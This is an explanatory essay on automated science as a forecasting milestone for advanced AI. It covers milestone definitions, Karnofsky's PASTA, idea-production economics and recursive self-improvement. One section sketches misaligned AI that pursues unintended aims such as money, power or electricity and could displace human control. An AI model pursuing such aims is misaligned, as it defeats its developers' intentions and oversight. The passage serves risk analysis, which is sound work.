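# Automated science and technology as the defining milestone for advanced AI

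## What a milestone for AI is, and what automating science would involve

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Many forecasts of advanced AI give a year for AGI's arrival. Some forecasters and heads of AI laboratories instead predict when AI will be able to advance science and technology on its own. A system might reach one of these milestones well before the other.

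A forecast of either event needs a milestone definition, which states what an AI system must be able to do, or must have done, for the event to count as having happened. Without one, nobody can tell afterwards whether the forecast was right. Small changes in the definition's wording can also move the forecast by decades.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example, from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. However, the combined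 forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far apart. They suspect a framing effect, and they note that respondents asked about full automation had first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

Forecasters also differ over which stage of a technology they are dating. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when ordinary products use it, and when it measurably affects society. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked it. American manufacturing took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains, though AI may well spread faster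 than electric motors did. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Better definitions would not end the disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different dates.

### Matching people across tasks

The more familiar milestone is general task parity, where AI performs as well as people on most or all tasks, not only research. Loose versions of it are hard to use. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) gives three reasons: the list of tasks never ends, "comparable to a competent human" has no clear meaning across those tasks, and a large enough collection of narrow skills could come close to meeting the definition while missing its point.

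The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a much tighter version, written for a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, with 2050 as the median year if they do. A footnote describes the event differently, as beating *top* human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which sets a higher standard of performance but is less precise about the share of tasks.

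One advantage of parity as a milestone is that researchers can measure partial progress by sampling tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, Mertens and colleagues expect success on most such tasks to reach 88% to 97% by 2030. That projection is for work of "minimally sufficient" quality on tasks that a language model could attempt. It is informative about office work but provides rather little evidence about whether AI could discover something nobody knew.

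Other researchers measure abilities instead of jobs. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. A score of 100% means matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

These approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks the claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or the efficiency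 of learning new skills, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so this is a demonstration and not a validated result, but it shows why "is it AGI yet?" is a poor forecasting question.

### Advancing science and technology

Milestones about science require AI to perform one function, advancing science and technology, rather than most of a long list of tasks. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky (2021) started from transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution most recently did. This definition describes the AI's consequences and leaves open what it can do. His candidate was AI that automates essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.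 He wanted to avoid some of the baggage of the AGI debate, and he thinks something narrower than AGI would be plenty to bring about such a change.

Karnofsky's reason is that innovation has a bottleneck, an input or step that limits the whole process however much the others improve. He argues that computers already play a part in innovation, but it still depends on human minds, and the human population only grows so fast. Removing that limit could completely change the pace of innovation, but AI that matched people at retail or bookkeeping would not remove it.

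For a forecaster, a science milestone differs greatly in practice from task parity. In most tests of parity, somebody already knows what a good answer looks like, whereas a judge of new research has to wait for an experiment, a proof or a result from a second laboratory to find out. An AI could also satisfy the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of parity while failing a tenth of a chemist's desk tasks and all of the physical ones, but a research process missing one necessary step produces nothing until a person supplies it. The science milestone is less demanding in one way, because it requires no ability outside research, such as selling insurance or running a school.

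The boundary is unclear, though, because scientists read, write, program, negotiate with suppliers and manage one another. An AI that could do all of that for research could also do a good deal of ordinary office work.

### The stages of research

Automating science would mean automating a sequence of rather different jobs. In a typical project, a team might look for a drug target for chronic kidney disease, meaning a molecule in the body (usually a protein) that a drug could act on to slow the illness.

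| Stage | In the kidney example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Going after scarring of the kidney and not some other part of the disease | A computer for the reading; other people for the money |
| Forming a hypothesis | Noticing in genetic data that people with a weak version of one gene scar less, and guessing that its protein drives scarring | A computer, once the team has access to the data |
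| Designing the test | Picking the cells, the controls and the number of repeats for an experiment that switches the gene off | A computer |
| Building tools and code | Writing the analysis program; making the edited cells | A computer for the program; a laboratory for the cells |
| Running the experiment | Growing the cells, then repeating the test in mice | A laboratory, and permission for the animal work |
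| Analysing | Comparing scarring with and without the gene | A computer |
| Checking | Rerunning the code; getting an independent group to repeat the result | A computer for the code; another laboratory for the repeat |
| Communicating | Writing the paper; convincing reviewers and a drug company | A computer for the writing; other people for the rest |

Only three of the eight rows can be done entirely on a computer, though most of the others need one for part of the work. Automating the computer work would still leave the slow parts. Suppose the project takes 24 months, with 8 months of work at a computer and 16 months of work with cells and mice, approvals, and waiting for replies. An AI that did all the computer work instantly would cut the project to 16 months, making it 1.5 times as fast. More generally, if computer work takes a fraction *s* of the total time, speeding up that work alone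 can never make the project more than 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That limit is 1.5 when *s* is one third, as in this example, and 10 when *s* is nine tenths.

This ceiling assumes that laboratory work stays the same, but it might change. Better hypotheses mean fewer wasted experiments, robots can work through the night, and many copies of an AI could plan hundreds of tests in parallel. How much these changes would raise the ceiling is an empirical question, and the answer surely varies by field. Pure mathematics needs no laboratory. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, although its experiments compete for expensive chips. A new medicine has to pass trials in human patients, which can go no faster than the patients' bodies respond.

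Completing a stage also differs from completing it without human help. Autonomy is the degree to which an AI does the work without people choosing the problem, correcting mistakes along the way or picking out the one good answer among many bad ones. If a biologist specifies every step of the kidney analysis and an AI writes all the code, the coding is automated but the AI has very little autonomy.

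One common measure of this is the task time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. The model's own running time may be quite different. A model's horizon is shorter at 80% success than at 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures horizons on software tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, and on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute's median expert expected a horizon of eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and its median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Eight hours of programming is a substantial task, but the kidney project runs for two years, and a mistake in the second month can ruin everything after it. A horizon measured on software is also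 almost no guide to how well a model would handle the work with mice.

### Early history

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument for a self-accelerating machine twice. The first time, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive development in science" at that stage, meaning progress far faster than any before, and thought human scientists might have to take a secondary role. He guessed this would happen in 1978. An editor of the volume added a note that some problems, such as psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them.

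Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His reasoning could still hold even though the date was wrong. His definition requires superiority at every intellectual activity, but the explosion depends only on machine design. Narrowing the definition to that one ability gives something close to the modern idea of automating AI research.

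The first research robots were far more limited. *The Automation of Science* (Ross King and colleagues, 2009) describes Adam, a robot at Aberystwyth University that studied yeast. Biologists believed that certain chemical reactions took place in yeast but did not know which genes encoded the enzymes responsible. Adam proposed candidate genes, chose strains of yeast that lacked them, grew the strains with and without particular nutrients, and compared the growth curves with its hypotheses. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The growth data supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence, and the researchers confirmed a few of Adam's conclusions by hand, using purified proteins. They also found that the literature already contained strong evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated those genes as unknown because its database was incomplete.

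Adam therefore covered the middle of the chain, from hypothesis through bench work to analysis, for one organism and one type of question, and people did the rest. The University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO* describes how two of the scientists helped build the model of yeast metabolism that Adam used, designed the basic format of the experiments, and later worked out why biologists had failed to connect those genes to the enzymes. A technician restocked supplies and removed waste. King and colleagues conceded that the knowledge Adam produced was "of a modest kind", but they did not think it trivial.

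The milestones that forecasters now propose for advanced AI are much broader than Adam's work, and they differ in how much of science they cover. Karnofsky's PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, covers all of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines "powerful AI" by its quality, as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The automated AI researcher, which OpenAI has made a target, covers only AI research, which doesn't involve waiting for experiments on mice.

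## PASTA: a process that automates scientific and technological advancement

Karnofsky introduced PASTA in a series of blog posts arguing that the 21st century could be the most important in human history. He defined PASTA as AI able to "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology. Most of the disagreement about PASTA is over a few words in this definition.

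The word "essentially" allows for people to keep a few tasks, but not many. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (October 2021), Karnofsky considered AI that could automate only 99% of what science and technology need. He conceded that the remaining 1% could plausibly hold progress back and lead to "dramatically less growth".

The percentage of tasks that AI automates can mislead, though, because the speedup depends on how long the remaining tasks take. Suppose a two-year project has 100 steps and AI does 99 of them instantly. The project goes about 730 times faster if the last step is a signature that takes a day, but only twice as fast if it is a year-long mouse study.

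"All of the human activities" includes engineering as well as science. Karnofsky's examples include writing academic papers, critiquing blueprints and designing manufacturing processes, so an AI that wrote brilliant papers but left people to turn them into products would not qualify. "Needed to speed up" excludes work such as professors' undergraduate teaching and committee duties, since science could presumably accelerate without AI doing either. The phrase doesn't specify how large the speed-up must be.

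PASTA may be a single system or a collection of systems working together. Holden Karnofsky used the concept to avoid the debate over AGI, but he had used a similar idea before. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* quotes a 2016 post in which he described AI that performs all the necessary functions of human scientists, "unaided by humans", in developing some other technology. The 2021 version covers science and technology in general and replaces "unaided" with the looser "essentially".

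### A route to PASTA

Karnofsky wrote for readers who knew little about machine learning, so he began with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It started with random moves and adjusted its network slightly after each game, until it could tell which positions tend to win. In principle, an AI could learn science the same way. Its moves would include downloading papers, taking notes and designing experiments, and a panel of human judges would rate how much it was speeding up science. He called this "wildly impractical" and offered it only as a starting intuition. A chess game ends with a clear result, but the judges might wait years to find out whether one of the AI's actions had worked.

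He expected developers to take a more piecemeal approach, training separate AIs for separate jobs on data from the people who already do them. Once AIs could fill several of the key roles, developers would train "manager" AIs to allocate and oversee the other AIs' work.

Some AIs would act as judges. One might assess whether a paper contains original ideas and another whether it contains errors, and an AI author could learn from their assessments without a person reading every draft. The judges would need training too. For originality, Karnofsky suggested having one AI rate old papers by how later researchers cited them, then using those ratings to train a judge that sees only a paper and the literature before it. That judge could rate a new paper as soon as it appeared.

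This is probably the weakest part of the route. Citations measure attention, and a mistaken paper can get many citations from people refuting it. An AI author that learns to satisfy a judge may learn to write papers that only sound original. The method looks more promising in mathematics, where software can check a formal proof, than in biology, where checking a result may require repeating the experiment.

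Karnofsky also thought AIs might acquire general skills first. An AI could need an enormous amount of trial and error to become good at learning from textbooks, but much less to learn chemistry afterwards. Large language models have developed more in this way than as a separate AI for each job.

He expected companies to build many systems, each with its own revenue, without anyone planning the whole process. Many of these systems would complement human scientists at first. Together they would take on more tasks until some set of them could do everything in science and technology that used to require a person. If so, PASTA may have no launch date. The last human step might be automated by a mundane product, such as a robot that handles laboratory animals, and a forecaster would have to notice that no other step still needed a person.

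There may not be much warning either. Karnofsky wrote in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that it would be "polite" of AI to pass a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to Nobel-worthy work, at even intervals over the decades, but he doubted that it would. He suggested that AI might instead match insects, then mice, then monkeys at their hardest intellectual tasks, and show little sign of being able to do science until very late. Or it might manage anything a person can do in one second, then anything a person can do in ten, a progression that resembles METR's time horizons.

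### Copies, speed and the loop

Karnofsky's main conclusion is that PASTA could lead to explosive scientific progress, because software is easy to copy. PASTA systems could copy themselves, make temporary copies for a single job, and run at different speeds. By contrast, a laboratory that wants another good chemist today has to find one, and raising one from birth takes a couple of decades.

Copying creates a feedback loop in which more ideas, including ideas for building better and cheaper PASTA systems, lead to more PASTA systems, which produce more ideas. Existing computers cannot complete this loop because people still have to do part of the work. Karnofsky notes in *A note on historical economic growth* that most mainstream theoretical models of growth imply this kind of acceleration.

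The loop works even if PASTA is only as good as people at making more PASTA, so it does not require an ultraintelligent machine like Good's. A system might also edit its own "mind" to become better at research, which could set off an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. Karnofsky left this possibility open but did not rely on it.

He thought the resulting technologies could be as significant as digital people, his term for computer simulations of human minds. In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, he gave at least a 50% chance that humans will stop being the main force in world events soon after transformative AI arrives, if it arrives this century.

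### Systems with aims of their own

Part of that 50% comes from misaligned AI, meaning AI with objectives that its developers did not intend. Training by trial and error selects for results, and the developers may know very little about what a system has learned to pursue. Karnofsky compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced many people who care more about power, status or enjoyment.

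He sketched several possibilities. A system trained to advance science might take every opportunity to do so, even filling the galaxy with research settlements. If developers trained systems mostly to make money, with science only a part of that, the systems might seek money and power. A system might also acquire an aim by accident. If it scored well in training whenever it gained control of more electricity, it could start pursuing electricity for its own sake. People might not notice the unintended aim until the system was already powerful.

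Most of this argument would apply to any very capable AI trained in the same way, whether or not it did science. Automated science makes the danger worse because a system that can invent almost anything can also invent weapons. Karnofsky mentions bioweapons and robot armies, and he points out that people could use these against each other even if the AI did exactly what they wanted.

### Cotra's forecasts

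To estimate when PASTA might be developed, Karnofsky drew on work about transformative AI in general. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where he and Ajeya Cotra both worked, had used that term since 2016 for AI with effects comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, estimated how much computation developers would need to train such an AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when they could afford it. Karnofsky said he found this forecast the most informative.

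In 2021 he gave a more than 10% chance that something "PASTA-like enough" to qualify as transformative AI would be developed by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. This excludes a system that automates research but speeds it up only slightly, and an AI that transforms the world without doing science. His figures are therefore not forecasts of automated science as such, and strictly they should be no higher than the chance of transformative AI of any kind.

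Karnofsky also compared his numbers with a survey of 352 AI researchers that Grace and colleagues published in 2017. It asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, which includes science but demands a lot more. The researchers gave this a probability of roughly 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, which is close to Karnofsky's own view. But their answers contradicted each other, because the median date was about 2061 for machines doing every task and about 2104 for automating AI research, which is one of those tasks. Karnofsky concluded that the researchers weren't thinking very hard about the questions. That seems fair, but it also means that their agreement with him is weak evidence for his forecast.

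### How large a speed-up?

The most direct objection to the definition is that it does not say how much faster science has to go. Magnus Vinding, a writer who doubts that AI will cause an explosion in growth, raised this in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The speed-up could be marginal or a factor of a thousand, and Vinding thought that Karnofsky sometimes assumed a large one without arguing for it.

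He added that full automation need not cause a jump. Computers and other machines already do most of the calculation, illustration, simulation and manufacturing that science uses. A scientist from the distant past might say we have already automated the vast majority of the work, yet growth has slowed since the 1960s. Going from 90% to 99% automation could take years and feel equally unremarkable.

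Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make science dramatically faster than it has ever been, though he did not claim that this was self-evident or that his series had tightly proved it. Another forum user gave a better reply in a separate exchange with Vinding. Training a skilled person takes about 20 years, that person works about eight hours a day, and no investor can pay to have more of them born. AI that matched people at the remaining tasks would have none of these limits. Earlier automation doesn't show what would happen then, because it always left people with essential work to do.

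The two sides differ on how quickly the later stages of automation will happen, which matters because of the ceiling on research speed from the previous section, 1/(1 − *s*). Automating 90% of the time that a project takes lets it go at most 10 times faster, and automating 99% lets it go at most 100 times faster. Going from 90% to 99% therefore raises the ceiling tenfold, as much as the first 90% did. If that step takes 30 years, the ceiling rises by about 8% a year, and Vinding's gradual picture looks right. If it takes three years, the ceiling more than doubles every year. The definition of PASTA is compatible with either pace.

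Vinding also doubts that more researchers would be enough. His essay *When Machines Improve Machines* argues that even a million times as many agents working on software would soon run short of hardware and energy, and would then have to advance the whole economy to get more. The forum user answered that AI would also build far more chip factories and mines, so computing power could grow without better chips. Vinding saw no reason to expect that to happen at explosive rates.

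One could repair the definition by adding a number. Cotra's report suggests defining transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Growth of 3% a year would become 30%, and the economy would double in under three years instead of about 23. Vinding objected to this as well, because economists might struggle to attribute the growth to software, and because AI could change who runs the world while the economy grew at 1% a year.

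Vinding also objects to the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. By his figures, the world economy roughly tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so the computer age has arguably been as profound already. Karnofsky accepted that "transformative AI" was too vague a term to give to superforecasters, but he knew of no better way to describe what he meant. To serve as a forecasting milestone, PASTA therefore needs a stated speed-up and a way to measure it. Vinding's objection is much weaker against the argument that very thorough automation would have enormous effects.

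### Laboratory hands and clinical trials

The definition also leaves open whether "human activities" include pipetting, feeding mice and enrolling patients. Karnofsky's October post suggests they do. His examples of incomplete automation include AI that can propose experiments but not run them, and AI that can run them but cannot get regulatory clearance. The clearance example implies that he meant "can" in a practical sense, since people would still have to do the work if an AI had the skill but not the permission.

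If PASTA includes physical laboratory work, it requires good robots as well as good software, and regulators who trust both. An AI that did all the computer work in the kidney project would not qualify, nor would one that automated all of mathematics. This definition would put the milestone later, perhaps much later, but it would fit Karnofsky's argument about removing the human bottleneck.

If the definition leaves out manual work, the milestone arrives sooner but the argument is weaker, because the kidney project would only shorten from 24 months to 16. In an intermediate case, AI does all the thinking and employs people to do the lab work. Science might then speed up considerably, because training a technician takes far less time than training an experienced scientist. But the number of available people would still limit progress, and on a strict reading this would not be PASTA.

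Clinical trials are a harder case. The definition covers human activities, such as recruiting, dosing and examining patients, but not the two years spent waiting to see whether their kidneys deteriorate. AI could therefore fully satisfy the definition while drug trials took about as long as they do now. Karnofsky acknowledged that waiting for real-world experiments could slow AI down "a lot", even if it did everything that people do.

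He answered that explosive growth might need only a few technologies. AI that kept improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes could produce ever more energy, materials and computing power without waiting for patients. He seems right that patients wouldn't slow this work, although AI would still need machines that can dig, build and test things. For neuroscience, he suggested that AI might run virtual experiments or learn much faster from real ones. He admitted that he had not explained how AI could do each necessary activity quickly, including running experiments and waiting for them to finish.

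## Why automating the production of ideas is argued to matter most

Karnofsky's argument requires automated research to have much larger effects than automated retail or bookkeeping. The economic reason to expect this is that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. Every factory that makes dental drills can work from the same design at once, while each drill can be used on only one patient at a time.

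Nonrival ideas give an economy increasing returns. If a company doubles its workers and factories but keeps the same design, it makes about twice as many drills. If it also finds a design that needs half as much labour and machinery, it makes four times as many. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this point, which they take from the economist Paul Romer, to AI. This gives an economic version of Karnofsky's feedback loop. Once AI does the research, the economy can spend its output on more of every input to research, and the better ideas then raise output again.

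### The idea production function

Whether this loop speeds up or fizzles out depends largely on how hard new ideas are to find. Economists describe this with an idea production function, an equation relating the rate of technological progress to research effort and to the stock of ideas already found. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use a standard version:

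growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*R* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. Economists usually measure *A* as total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

The exponent λ measures how much the growth rate rises when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, it raises the growth rate by only about 41%, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work or some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

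The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate forever. If β is 3, the growth rate that the same number of researchers can produce falls to an eighth each time technology doubles.

Technology grows steadily only if research effort increases fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The long-run growth rate of technology is then λ/β times that of research effort. If λ/β is one third, research effort has to grow by 3% a year for technology to grow by 1%.

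### Measuring how fast ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence that β is well above zero. It treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity (explained in the 2017 working paper), so if the number of researchers rises while growth stays the same, each researcher must be contributing less.

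They found this almost everywhere they looked. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip density, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, summarizes their results for other fields. Keeping crop yields improving at the same pace took almost 24 times as many researchers for corn and soybeans, and six to ten times as many for cotton and wheat. Life expectancy has risen by about two years a decade since 1950, but sustaining this took almost 16 times as much research. Across 15,000 American companies, research productivity fell by about 9% a year, so the same growth would require about 15 times as many researchers as 30 years earlier.

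Trammell and Korinek report Bloom and colleagues' estimate that λ/β is about one third for the whole economy, so β is about 3 if λ is 1. But the data cannot separate the two exponents, so both could be very low or very high.

Moore's law is the best-known case of ideas getting harder to find, but it also comes from a field where research has produced unusually large gains. The number of researchers increased 18-fold, while chip density increased by a factor of millions. Trammell and Korinek put λ/β for semiconductors at about 5, assuming that the industry didn't benefit from discoveries made elsewhere.

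The one-third estimate might also be too low for AI researchers. As research has expanded, it has drawn in less able researchers, which makes ideas look harder to find than they are. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu, who correct for this and estimate λ/β at about three fifths. AI companies would not face this decline in average ability, because they could run many copies of their best system.

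Some economists explain the same history differently. They think extra researchers barely help, perhaps because experiments have to happen one after another. Progress would then have a maximum speed, and automation would only help reach it. Others think companies limit innovation because each new product destroys the profits from the last one. If AI made inventions arrive faster, each would earn money for less time, and companies might not invest enough to keep growth accelerating. Both explanations are hard to rule out, and either would weaken the case for treating automated research as a turning point.

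### When growth becomes explosive

Aghion and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any time. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date. Real output can't be infinite, so a Type II result means that growth speeds up until something outside the model stops it.

They show that automating all goods production is enough for a Type I explosion if technology keeps improving. Automating all idea production can produce a Type II explosion even if people still make the goods. In the notation used here, with λ equal to 1, the Type II result requires β to be below 1, but the economy-wide estimate of β is about 3.

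The effect of partial automation depends on how easily one research task can substitute for another. If the tasks are strong complements, so that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another, the tasks that still need people limit the whole process. Automating a few more then gives a one-off boost without making growth explode. Aghion and colleagues treat this as the natural case. But if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and long-run growth is permanently higher.

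If tasks substitute for each other more easily, growth can explode before automation is complete. In one example, AI does half the tasks in production and half in research. Growth explodes if ideas get harder to find quite slowly (β = 0.5), but not if β is 3.

An example shows what the estimates imply. The numbers are illustrative, but Trammell and Korinek derive the condition they lead to. Suppose output is *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6, where *K* is capital, such as machines and computers, and *L* is a fixed number of workers. Suppose also that AI does all the research and that research effort grows in proportion to capital.

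1. Capital comes from saved output, so in the long run it grows in proportion to output. Capital is then proportional to *A*^(1/0.6), and a 1% improvement in technology eventually leads to about 1.67% more capital.
2. Research effort grows with capital, so *R*^λ is proportional to *A*^(λ/0.6).
3. Substituting this into the idea production function makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ/0.6 − β).

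Growth therefore accelerates only if λ/0.6 is greater than β. If λ is 1, λ/0.6 is about 1.67, while β is about 3, so automating research alone is not enough. That conclusion is less secure under Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that λ/β is three fifths. The condition requires this ratio to exceed 0.6, so their estimate would put the economy almost exactly on the threshold. In a simpler model that Trammell and Korinek also use, where output depends only on technology and labour, the ratio would have to exceed 1.

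If AI also replaces the workers who make goods, output becomes *A* × *K*, and machines can build more machines without needing more workers. Better technology makes them multiply faster, which also increases research effort. Growth then accelerates for any finite β, though a high β delays it. Land and minerals don't change the result much. If they have a 5% share of output, the exponent on capital is 0.95 and the comparison becomes 20 against 3. With λ equal to 1 and β equal to 3, growth would accelerate once labour's exponent fell from 0.6 to below one third, which means automating a little under half of production work.

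On these numbers, automating production does more for long-run growth than automating research. Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, whereas the effects of automating research alone are more ambiguous.

Automated research could still have very large effects without an explosion. Suppose technology grows by 1% a year and AI suddenly multiplies research effort by 100, where it stays. With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology doubles in a little over two years. Growth then slows, returning to 1% after 33 years, by which time technology has improved 4.6-fold. At the old rate that would have taken about 150 years. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1.5, the ratio of λ to β and the eventual gain are the same, but the first doubling takes 12 years and the whole process takes 60. Bloom and colleagues' data cannot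 show which pair of values is closer to the truth.

A temporary surge in research might also lead to permanent acceleration. Trammell and Korinek point out that faster research would bring forward the invention of machines that can do all production work. This is probably the best economic argument for treating automated research as the milestone, because such research would matter most as a route to automating everything else.

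*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research separately. Better chips and AI software help research in every other field, and higher output pays for more research. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

According to their column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, if every sector is automated equally, growth doubles once AI does 8% of the tasks and becomes explosive at 13%. The 13% threshold is much lower than the one in the worked example, mainly because returns to hardware research have been so high. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in producing final goods.

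The 13% figure depends on unautomated tasks never becoming a serious bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks matter in practice, although fast enough automation could overcome them. They also note that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach very fast growth. The threshold is surprisingly low, but for these reasons it is a poor basis for a forecast. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives more weight to practical limits and forecasts that AI will add 3% to 9% to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end.

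### AI research on fixed hardware

Automating the production of ideas is most likely to be enough by itself to accelerate progress in AI research. A more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then look for better algorithms. If *A* is now the efficiency of AI software and the number of chips is fixed, research effort grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so it rises as *A* grows if λ/β is greater than 1.

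Estimates for software are much closer to this threshold than the estimate for the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Eth and Davidson, which found that the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has not grown quite that fast, so λ/β would be above 1. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, made estimates for several kinds of software. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett summarise them in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, writing that a "software-only singularity" might be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input.

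Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It gives about 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips, and about 80% for one in which AI helps to produce more of them. These are judgements about what happens after the research is automated, not about when it will be automated.

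All these estimates extrapolate from human researchers, whose numbers grew gradually, to a sudden abundance of AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions this extrapolation. The usual models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether a field has a thousand researchers or a billion, but at some point there may not be enough separate, useful work for them all.

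The models also assume that enough mediocre researchers can replace a great one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems wrong, and the paper instead separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Making software more efficient is like having more researchers, but it doesn't help with a task that none of them can do.

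*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that AI progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Full automation of research does not guarantee this, because ideas might get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much an improvement in efficiency raises AI capabilities. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and find that a 10% gain in efficiency adds about 0.65 points. The third is how much an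 extra point on the index raises research effort, and they have almost no direct evidence about it.

They can still calculate how large the third quantity would have to be. If a 10% gain in efficiency adds 0.65 points, those points must raise research effort by about 10% for the loop to sustain itself, so each extra point must raise it by about 15%.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16-point rise from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would take a roughly tenfold gain.

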